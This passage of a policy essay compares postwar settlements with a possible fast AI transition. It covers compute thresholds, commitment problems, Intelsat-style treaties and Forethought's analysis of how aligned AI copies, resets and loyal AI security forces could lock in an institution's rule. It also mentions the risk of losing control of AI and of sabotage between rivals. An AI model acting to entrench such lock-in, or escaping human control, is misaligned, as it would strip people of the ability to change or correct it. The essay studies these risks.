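- Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move into the east, but no foreign troops or nuclear weapons could be stationed there.
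- Germany could join whatever alliances it liked.
- The four powers gave up all their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole.

The most difficult issue was Germany's alliance membership. Soviet negotiators proposed a neutral Germany, then a Germany in both alliances, and then a plan to let the two states unite immediately while the four powers kept their rights for at least five more years. Kohl refused all three proposals. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, still formally Soviet allies, also opposed neutrality, because they thought a Germany without allies would arm itself more heavily.

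Gorbachev gave way when he met Kohl in mid-July. NATO had just promised to change its strategy, and Gorbachev had just beaten his critics at a party congress and badly needed money. West Germany eventually agreed to pay about 12 billion marks towards withdrawing and rehousing the Soviet troops, and to lend another 3 billion without interest.

The Soviet Union had a legal veto over German unification and an army in East Germany, but it used them mainly to bargain for better terms. A veto protects the existing arrangement, which by 1990 was disintegrating. When a Soviet diplomat insisted that nobody could leave his country out, Zoellick replied that only the Soviet Union could leave itself out, since unification was going ahead anyway. This is a limit of veto player theory, which assumes that things stay as they are if the players fail to agree.

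### Poland's border

In early 1990, Kohl would not commit to the Oder–Neisse line. He pointed out that the Potsdam protocol had left the border to a peace settlement, but Luy thinks he was really worried about losing voters to the far right in that year's election. Poland's government supported German self-determination and expected a clear answer on the border in return, according to *The Polish-German Border in the Light*, a study of the 1990 agreements. Bush quietly reassured the Polish prime minister, and on 6 March Kohl's coalition agreed to guarantee the line. Poland's foreign minister joined the Two Plus Four ministers in Paris on 17 July to settle the matter.

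The six governments declared Germany's borders definitive and required Germany and Poland to confirm their shared border in a separate treaty. They also required Germany to remove anything in its constitution that conflicted with those borders. Germany therefore repealed the accession clause in Article 23, so no further "parts of Germany" could join.

In the *Treaty between the Federal Republic of Germany and the Republic of Poland* (1990), signed in Warsaw on 14 November, the two countries called their border "inviolable now and in future" and renounced all claims against each other. They defined its course by referring to existing documents. These were the agreement East Germany had made with Poland in 1950, which West Germany had rejected at the time, and later documents, including a 1989 one on the waters of the Oder Bay.

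The long-delayed talks that could have reopened Germany's eastern border made the Oder–Neisse line permanent. Germany gave up a claim to land east of the line that few of its politicians still took seriously, and got unity in return. Unification also ended its old argument that only a united Germany could settle the border.

### Sarotte's argument about speed

In her 2009 book *1989*, the historian Sarotte asks why the order that emerged looked so much like the old one. She compares four plans, which she names after architectural styles. This summary is based on Mock's 2011 review, *Answering the “German Question,” 1989-1990*.

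| Sarotte's label | The plan | Who backed it | Why it lost or won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | The four victors decide Germany's future together | The Soviet Union, late 1989 | Kohl refused, and the other powers gave it little support |
| Revivalism | Two German states form a confederation and grow together over decades | Kohl, November 1989 | Kohl dropped it after cheering crowds met him in Dresden |
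| Heroism | Pan-European institutions replace both alliances, or East Germany stays separate and reforms itself | Gorbachev; East German dissidents | Gorbachev never worked out the details, and the dissidents had few followers |
| Prefab | NATO, the European Community and the Basic Law extend eastwards | Kohl and Bush | It was ready to use |

A simple calculation shows why it mattered so much that the old institutions were ready to use. Suppose extending them is worth 10, and a new settlement is worth 12 but takes two years to negotiate. If there is a 25 per cent chance each year that Soviet consent disappears, the new settlement is worth only 6.75 on average. Extending the old institutions is the better choice whenever the annual risk is above about 9 per cent. The real risk seems to have been higher. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait diverted American attention in August 1990, the Soviet foreign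 minister resigned that December, and hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991.

Speed helps explain why Germany kept the Basic Law, but American and West German preferences do more to explain why the united country was in NATO. The Soviet plan to unite Germany first and settle its alliances later would have been at least as fast, but Kohl and Bush turned it down because they wanted Germany in NATO. *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a study of American strategy after the Cold War, argues that the Bush administration saw a chance to "lock in its Cold War victory" and deliberately took it. NATO also had assets it could adapt to new purposes, which made it easier for the two governments to act on their preference.

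Mock mainly criticises Sarotte for leaving readers to assume that all four plans were equally plausible. In *1989*, a review in Times Higher Education, Dale (2009) thinks the book relies too much on strong leaders and chance. Dale also stresses that the quick fix risked dividing Europe again because it used institutions built for a divided Europe. One source of Russian resentment is still disputed. Dale accepts that Western leaders broke assurances not to expand NATO eastwards. Zoellick denies that they made any such commitment and says he was already keeping Polish membership possible in 1990.

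### How internal boundaries became borders

The Soviet Union had 15 republics and Yugoslavia had six. When they broke up, the boundaries between republics became international borders. Officials had drawn these boundaries for administration, however, and sometimes altered them casually. The Soviet government moved Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, for example, when the transfer made little practical difference.

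For Yugoslavia, the European Community set up an arbitration commission under the French judge Robert Badinter. Serbia wanted to know whether its boundaries with Croatia and Bosnia counted as frontiers in international law. In January 1992 the Badinter Commission answered yes, in roughly these steps:

1. Yugoslavia was dissolving, so its republics were successor states and not rebels.
2. Republics could change the boundaries between them only by free agreement, as Yugoslavia's own constitution had required.
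3. Without an agreement, those boundaries became international borders under *uti possidetis*, the principle that African governments had applied to colonial boundaries.
4. Changes made by force had no legal effect.

The third step was the most disputed. The commission relied on a 1986 judgment about Burkina Faso and Mali, in which the International Court of Justice had linked the principle to independence "wherever it occurs". Critics replied that the case concerned former colonies and that the commission had ended its quotation just before the court mentioned the withdrawal of an administering power.

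In *Borders in dispute*, Boonen (2015) shows how much the principle had changed. In nineteenth-century Latin America, it could give land to whoever actually held it, and local leaders chose which colonial units became states. By the 1990s, it protected the legal boundary and covered only the highest-ranking units, so it excluded Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and Chechnya, a republic within Russia. Boonen argues that diplomats came to prefer old boundaries after 1945 because dividing India and Palestine between peoples had led to so much violence, and doubts that negotiators keep these boundaries simply because they are obvious to everyone.

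### The same rule, with war and without it

By the time the Badinter Commission gave its opinion, the Yugoslav army and Serb militias already held more than a quarter of Croatia. War spread to Bosnia in April 1992 and killed about 100,000 people there. Serbia's leaders had little reason to accept the existing republican borders, because they controlled most of the heavy weapons and expected to gain land. They also appealed to a rival principle, that self-determination belonged to peoples and not to republics. Serbs made up about 12 per cent of Croatia's population and 31 per cent of Bosnia's.

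Most of the Soviet republics separated without fighting, although about 25 million ethnic Russians lived outside Russia. In August 1991 President Yeltsin's spokesman said that Russia might question its borders with republics that left the Soviet Union. Ukraine and Kazakhstan protested, and Yeltsin's government backed down because it needed the other republics' help to get rid of the Soviet central government. In December the leaders of eleven republics promised to respect one another's existing borders.

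The two federations followed the same rule with very different results, so the rule cannot have determined whether there was war or peace. The strongest republic's choice mattered more, and a later Russian government chose differently. In 2008 Russia fought Georgia and recognised two of its regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. By then it had also fought two wars to keep Chechnya, which the 1991 rule had left inside Russia.

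Old boundaries still shaped what the challengers asked for, though precedent is a much better guide to where people will draw a line than to whether they will fight over it. Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Crimea had been administrative units, and so had Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008. In 2022 Russia claimed Ukrainian provinces by name although it fully controlled none of them. The boundaries of Yugoslavia's republics also outlasted the war there. The peace agreement of 1995 divided Bosnia internally but kept its outer border.

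### How much one case can prove

Many of the outcomes have several possible explanations, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. When the Oder–Neisse line survived, millions of Poles lived east of it, everyone knew where it ran, Germany's allies insisted on it, and hardly any German leader wanted to move it. Any one of these might have been enough. The UN Charter did not change either, but no government tried to amend it in those years.

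Zelikow and Rice list 13 developments that shaped German unification, from Hungary's decisions about its border to Gorbachev's survival at the party congress. They included a development only if its absence would have changed the outcome, it might really not have happened, and earlier events did not determine it. If each had a 90 per cent chance of going as it did, given those before it, the chance of all 13 doing so was only about 25 per cent. Participants in a negotiation may exaggerate how much depended on it, but even with a shorter list, this single outcome would be weak evidence for any general theory.

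Assessments of the 1991 borders have also changed over time. In 1999 the borders looked like a success for *uti possidetis*, at least outside Yugoslavia and the Caucasus. Since 2014 it has seemed more likely that they had lasted because Russia was too weak, or too friendly, to challenge them.

The line between the two German states is more informative, because the explanations imply different outcomes for it. It was old, precisely marked, familiar and backed by nuclear weapons on both sides, but it stopped being an international border within a year. Most of it survives as a boundary between German federal states, because in 1990 East Germany restored the states it had abolished in 1952. Familiarity preserved the line's course but could not keep Germany divided once Soviet troops stopped defending the East German government.

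Korea's division survived the same shock. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and soon cut its support for the North, and China recognised the South in 1992. A famine then killed at least hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, but the government kept control. It had never relied on Soviet troops as East Germany's government had. The last Chinese troops had left in 1958, and it had its own army of about a million. East Germans could watch West German television, leave through Hungary and get a West German passport, while North Koreans had no comparable way out.

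The division of Germany therefore ended with bipolarity because it depended on the Soviet army, while the division of Korea survived because local forces could maintain it. The comparison is imperfect, because neighboring China kept sending food and fuel, so North Korea never lost its outside support as completely as East Germany did.

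## Which of these mechanisms could recur in a fast AI transition

Each mechanism that kept the postwar arrangements in place depended on some condition. The division of Germany, for example, depended on the Soviet army. Most of these conditions lasted for decades, but a fast AI transition could change them in months.

| Mechanism | What it needed after 1945 | Would that hold if AI shifted power within months? |
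|---|---|---|
| Amendment vetoes | Governments still wanted the institution, even if they disliked its rules | Yes, unless one state grew strong enough to ignore the institution |
| Reinterpretation | Other governments had years to get used to a new reading | Doubtful, because events could overtake the new reading first |
| Switching costs | Any replacement promised only a modest improvement | Often not |
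| Beneficiaries | People kept their gains long enough to organise around them | Partly, because firms organise quickly but can also lose their position quickly |
| Obvious lines | The line went on dividing the same things | Yes for borders, no for limits on computing power |
| Rival blocs | Two powers stayed far ahead and could judge each other's strength | Uncertain |
| Nuclear deterrence | Each side could retaliate after an attack | Probably, at least at first |
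| No peace conference | Both sides could afford to wait | Not for a side that expected to fall behind |

Vetoes are the easiest mechanism to recreate, because an institution's founders still write its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and leaves room to add others. Even if both had to approve every change, two vetoes would probably be easier to overcome than the UN's five. But a veto only preserves the existing terms. The Soviet Union's veto was worth little in 1990, when the arrangement it protected was collapsing, and a veto could likewise be worth little in a treaty written for AI systems that are already outdated.

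### A replacement that pays for itself in three years

In the earlier payback example, a replacement institution yielded 12 a year instead of 10 and took 15 years to recover its cost of 30. Suppose AI creates opportunities that the old institution cannot handle, so that the replacement yields 20 while the old one still yields 10. The replacement then recovers its cost in three years, and even a government that looks only five years ahead has reason to switch. Members can also accept more risk. Leaving aside the building cost, the chance of ending up with no institution would have to reach one in two to cancel the gain, up from one in six.

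Rapid change can also help an old institution survive. If further advances make the replacement useless after two years, it will have returned only 20 of the 30 it cost. Members would do better to keep the old institution, even if they all thought it outdated, because no replacement would last long enough to recover its cost.

Investment in data centres is a weak source of lock-in for a similar reason. Technology companies have usually written off their servers over five or six years, while the palace that the League of Nations built in Geneva is still in use. A company that must soon replace its chips anyway can choose ones that suit a new rule at little extra cost. The buildings and power lines last much longer, so a decision about where to put a data centre is harder to reverse than one about what to run in it.

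Owners of short-lived equipment have a strong reason to resist delay. If chips are useful for five years, a rule that idles them for one year takes away a fifth of their working life. Firms and investors may therefore fight hard over next year's rules, but they have less reason than Japan's former tenants to defend one rule for decades. A shareholder can sell in seconds, and a company that benefits from a rule today may want a different one when a competitor overtakes it. AI companies also have few votes, though they have money and the government wants their products. The US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

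### Computing thresholds as obvious lines

Several AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same number in laws later that year. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used 10²⁵.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations was probably attractive because the number was round and companies and officials already knew it. Nothing special happens to a model at that point, but a legislator who preferred 3 × 10²⁶ would have had to justify that figure. Small changes to the limit are also hard to defend, for the reason Schelling gave about rivers. If a company persuades lawmakers to double the limit, its competitors can ask for another doubling, and the next obvious stopping place is 10²⁷.

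But a computing threshold, unlike a border between towns, does not keep separating the same models. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is also below the European threshold. The threshold could therefore remain in law after the law had lost most of its effect.

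Lawmakers foresaw this and provided ways to revise the thresholds. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the change. Both thresholds are far easier to amend than the UN Charter, so if one stays unchanged, it will be because nobody can agree on a better number, not because a veto protects it.

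### Why a rising power cannot promise to keep today's terms

Fast shifts in power also make agreements harder to reach. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that two states may fight even when both would prefer a particular deal to war. If one of them expects to be much stronger soon, it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because nobody will be able to make it do so. This commitment problem can arise even when neither side misreads the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

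Powell (2006) gave a general condition for bargaining to break down, which is that power shifts from one round to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of these benefits, and the winner would take the rest. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but A's new AI will cut that chance to 10 per cent by next year. Both value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's.

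1. If B fights now, it can expect 48 a year, which is worth 480 in total.
2. From next year, A could expect 72 a year by fighting, so it will never leave B more than 28.
3. The most A can credibly offer B is all 100 this year and 28 a year afterwards, which is worth 352.
4. B therefore attacks, although a permanent even split, worth 500 to each, would have been better for both.

If the same shift takes ten years, at five percentage points a year, peace is possible. A can pay B 84 in the first year, 4 less each year until the tenth, and 8 a year after that. At every stage, B expects as much from these payments as it would from fighting, and A does better by paying than by going to war. A ends up equally strong in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the speed of the shift.

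The early Cold War looked more like the slow version. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which it lost in 1949, although some Americans had proposed doing so. The Soviet arsenal took years to become a serious threat to American cities, and another major war would have been ruinous. Fearon thinks that even in 1914, German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made war more likely only in combination with other causes.

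Patell and Guest apply the problem to an American lead in AI. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer, and one president's promise might not hold if the country's leaders or their aims changed. But they think reassurance becomes easier if a rival is unsure that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that lead to destroy other states. If the rival thinks each of these is as likely as not, given the ones before it, it will put the chance of all three at one in eight.

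*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment can change what states do when their survival is at stake. This seems too strong, because nuclear powers have lived with some risk to their survival for decades, and although some have clashed, none has fought an all-out war against another.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength. The equivalent for AI might be controls built into chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses using such controls to assure major states that AI development will not upset the balance of power. In the example above, the controls would help if they stretched the shift from one year to ten.

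### Where the comparison with the nuclear age is weak

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why Cold War experience may be a poor guide. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead. The superpowers also took decades to develop ways of managing nuclear risk, and nobody has done the same for AI more capable than people. People could also lose control of the AI itself, so the outcome might not depend only on what the parties to an agreement did.

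The first point undermines Waltz's case for two rival blocs, which relied on each being able to judge the other's strength. It also makes the commitment problem harder to predict, because a government's decision whether to fight depends on how large it thinks the shift in power will be.

The shift might also be smaller than many people expect. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They also cite other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Sceptics add that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production. If they are right, 1945 is a better guide, because governments would have years to adjust.

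### Talks without a treaty

The United States and China have begun to create a forum. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), still calls it AI.

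The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before they met. The day after the agreement, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

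So far, little here could become locked in. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva in 2014, have not produced a treaty either. They work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. They also cover weapons, not the general-purpose systems companies are building.

The German peace conference never met because each bloc could foresee what it might lose. Governments know much less about who will lead in AI, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) presents this as a reason to bargain early. The paper argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. This is the commitment problem again, because uncertainty may persuade both governments to sign an agreement but won't make the eventual winner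 comply with it.

### MacAskill's case that some choices could last almost for ever

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that choices made during the AI transition could last far longer than anything settled in 1945. He is responding to the objection that the effects of present actions, other than human extinction, will fade over very long periods.

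MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed, but he thinks the causes of change could end. Rulers die, they cannot fix their successors' values, and new technology or foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced AI might let rulers live much longer, design successors who agree with them and set up AI-run institutions that never abandon their original goals. Invention would slow once people had discovered nearly everything, and a single dominant power, or very strong defences, could keep outsiders from interfering.

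Rulers would not need all of this at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover.

How long the regime lasts depends heavily on the doubling of its terms. If each extension has a 90 per cent chance of success, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the first ten terms all succeed, by which time the regime has lasted more than 10,000 years. If every term is 10 years long, the same 35 per cent chance gives it only a century.

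The postwar record does not show such doubling. Moscow used force to keep its bloc together in 1953, 1956 and 1968, but this did not make its hold more secure each time, and the bloc collapsed in 1989. MacAskill could reply that Gorbachev came to power because older leaders had died, that he did not share their views, and that AI might prevent both the deaths and the change in views. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on rulers acquiring technologies they do not yet have and using them before rivals or rebels intervene.

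Prediction is a harder problem for MacAskill, because it remains even if all the mechanisms work. He needs effects that last and also make the future predictably better or worse. The drafters of the UN Charter could foresee that the veto would be hard to remove, but not whether the world would be better off with it after 80 years, let alone 10,000. The direction does seem clear in some of MacAskill's cases, such as a cruel dictator who never dies. It is much less clear for most choices about how to write an AI treaty.

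### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

One way to avoid making early mistakes permanent is to agree in advance on when to renegotiate. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, did this successfully. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) tells its history.

The United States, which had a large technical lead, signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. In return for these favourable terms, it had to convene negotiations on permanent ones.

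The talks opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the next year, and governments agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

The UN had also promised to reconsider its rules after ten years, but Article 109(3) required only a vote on whether to hold a conference, whereas Intelsat's members had to negotiate. Expectations mattered at least as much. Everyone thought that the American lead would shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The United States wanted to make the early decisions, above all about which type of satellite to use, and cared less about control afterwards. A country that expects to grow weaker can credibly promise concessions, because it will probably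 have to make them anyway.

With AI, the leader may expect its advantage to grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence to move faster. They also note that AI matters more to the military than communications satellites did, and that the United States depends more on its allies for AI, especially for chips made in Taiwan and Dutch chip-making machines. The allies have some bargaining power as long as that dependence lasts.

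Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which MacAskill describes as work in progress, includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have these features:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and amendments would need two-thirds.
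- Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a threshold the project could change.
- Companies could buy shares but would get no votes, and 10 per cent of the shares would go to countries that followed the rules.
- The terms would be interim. Members would agree on definitive ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The shares would create beneficiaries on purpose, much as land reform did in Japan. The flexible threshold is also sensible, because MacAskill thinks methods could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A model that had needed 10²⁷ operations would then need only 10²².

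The timing of the renegotiation is the weak point. If AGI quickly leads to far more powerful systems, as MacAskill expects, then five years after AGI the leading state would have the least reason to give anything up. The United States could also use its 52 per cent to block new terms, and the draft has no clause ending the interim terms if talks failed. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force through four years of negotiation. This did little harm because the American lead was shrinking, but during a fast AI transition, four more years on the old terms could decide the outcome.

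MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and no country could unlock the models alone. These safeguards follow Fearon's remedy of limiting the rising state's new strength, and they matter more than the treaty's deadline. An earlier deadline would also help. If members had to renegotiate every year from the start, less power would shift between rounds, and weaker members could ask for changes while the leader still needed their chips.

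## Whether a single AI leader would fix terms by dominance

MacAskill designed his physical safeguards to stop the United States from using a lead in AI to override the project's other members. If the safeguards failed, or governments never agreed to them, one state, company or coalition might gain AI far stronger than any rival's (a unipolar AI lead). The leader might then keep terms in place without anyone else's consent.

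In divided Germany, deterrence kept the terms in place, since Moscow and Washington each had the means to attack across the line but neither dared. Under dominance, by contrast, only one side can change the terms, so they last as long as they suit that side. The United States, for example, could end the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system in 1971 without its partners' consent.

The argument that an AI leader would fix terms has four premises:

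1. The lead is so large that rivals can neither resist nor retaliate.
2. It lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
3. The leader can turn it into control over what other states do.
4. The leader wants fixed terms more than it wants to keep its options open.

If each of the four premises were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be about 41 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull ahead of others. It makes American dominance in AI an explicit aim, though a government can want to lead without wanting to fix terms permanently.

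### How AI could hold an institution to its goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how a dominant institution could stay in power and keep its goals in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, whether or not anyone wants a change, so human extinction would count. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

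Written rules preserve goals poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. An institution could store an AI that had discussed its founders' wishes with them at length, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. Storage errors would hardly matter. If each copy of the data has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, and among five about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies on several continents would protect the data from local disasters.

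The institution would also need staff who carried out its goals faithfully. AI could do this work if its makers could align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intended. Nobody can yet do that reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could afford slow, expensive checks because it could ban competitors. To stop its systems' goals from drifting as they learned, it could:

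- reset them often to a state it had already tested
- have copies with less exposure to new information check the work of those with more
- brief several fresh copies on a hard case in different ways and compare their answers
- as a last resort, forbid inquiries that might change their values, or halt technological progress altogether

An institution with uncontested military and economic power could then prevent disruption from outside. It would have to stop other groups from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming rival powers, or settling in space beyond its reach. They argue that even assigning one AI to watch each person would use only a small part of the economy's capacity, because AI systems would probably far outnumber people.

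Their list of what has brought down governments in the past resembles MacAskill's.

| Source of instability | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or something close to one |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | Much longer lives, or AI rulers that do not age |
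| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The end of major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it succeed | Armies and police forces made up of loyal AI |

Removing some of the things that end dictatorships would matter more than removing others. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years. Loyal AI forces could make a much bigger difference. In November 1989, East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall to crowds they could have fired on, and automated guards might have followed their orders.

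The paper claims only that such an institution is feasible. Perhaps hardly anyone would choose a government they could never change. Finnveden and colleagues also think some stability could be good, for example if it protected human rights or let people change the rules only by voting. They are less confident about alignment and drift than about storing goals or preventing disruption.

They take a leader's dominance for granted, so their argument is mainly about what the leader could do with it. In their clearest case, most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together. Rivals could even jointly design AI to enforce a compromise, which would ease the commitment problem. Terms could then last without any one state having imposed them.

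### Drift and quarrels within the leading group

A majority vote among copies of an AI removes random errors but not shared ones. If a new argument could lead every copy to the same wrong conclusion, the vote would reach that conclusion too. Error correction does not help either, because it ensures only that a computer runs its program correctly, and learning is part of the program. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and suggest keeping the systems away from information that would lead them to such conclusions. But an institution that stops learning may fall behind, so this is safe only if it has no serious rivals left.

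People would also have to agree on which terms to fix. The victors of 1945 controlled all of Germany and still could not agree on a government for it. A winning coalition could also turn on its own members, a danger Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them combine to leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has reason not to join.

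Davidson thinks the danger is smaller for allies who share an ideology, and for a single country whose government can stop a faction from breaking away. An American president would struggle to fix terms for good because governments change.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The American arsenal was very small. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* counts 9 American bombs at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948, and says the United States had no clear strategy for using them. In early 1947 it probably had no fully assembled bomb.

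In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Secrecy helped to hide the weakness of the American arsenal from Moscow, but it also left most American politicians unable to judge what the atomic monopoly was worth.

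The United States tried to settle the terms while it was ahead. On 14 June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

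Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up any controls. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

The two governments disagreed mainly about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have known how to build more even after disposing of those. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have surrendered its advantage without knowing whether anyone was building a bomb in secret.

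Washington could have threatened war if Moscow refused, but a few dozen atomic bombs might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war, so Moscow could refuse fairly safely. American officials also overestimated how long their lead in atomic weapons would last, which gave them little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, while many scientists expected it to take about five. Spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union do it within the scientists' estimate.

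Building more warheads did not restore the American lead. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but by then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities.

A lead in AI might be easier to turn into control than a lead in nuclear weapons. A bomb can only destroy or threaten, whereas AI could also run factories, design weapons and break into a rival's networks, so its owner would have options between mass killing and doing nothing. AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. But software is easier to steal than a bomb. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium after spies had described the American design. A thief can copy an AI model outright, though running it on a large scale still takes many chips. An article in Lawfare argues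 that weapons spread quickly between capable states even before the digital era, and that AI will spread faster.

### American dominance after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave the United States a broader lead than the bomb had. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that no state in modern history had been so far ahead in military, economic and technological power at once. He expected this lead to keep the peace, because no rival was strong enough to contest American leadership. He also expected it to last, because a country in Europe or Asia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours, and they would resist it long before it could threaten the United States across an ocean.

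As Wohlforth predicted, no great power went to war with the United States, and its allies stayed allied with it. But its lead did not let it dictate what other countries did. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite American opposition, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

The United States was also less interested in fixed terms than the fourth premise requires. It enlarged NATO, and it attacked Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. If Ikenberry is right that American restraint kept the allies content, their consent explains some of the stability that a theory of dominance would attribute to American power.

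Russia and China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout this period, so the first premise never fully held. An AI leader that could disarm them would have a kind of dominance that no state has had since 1949.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain that kind of dominance. It would secretly spoil training runs or, if that failed, attack data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would dare to try for dominance. The paper calls this result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and combines it with limits on the spread of dangerous AI and with continued competition.

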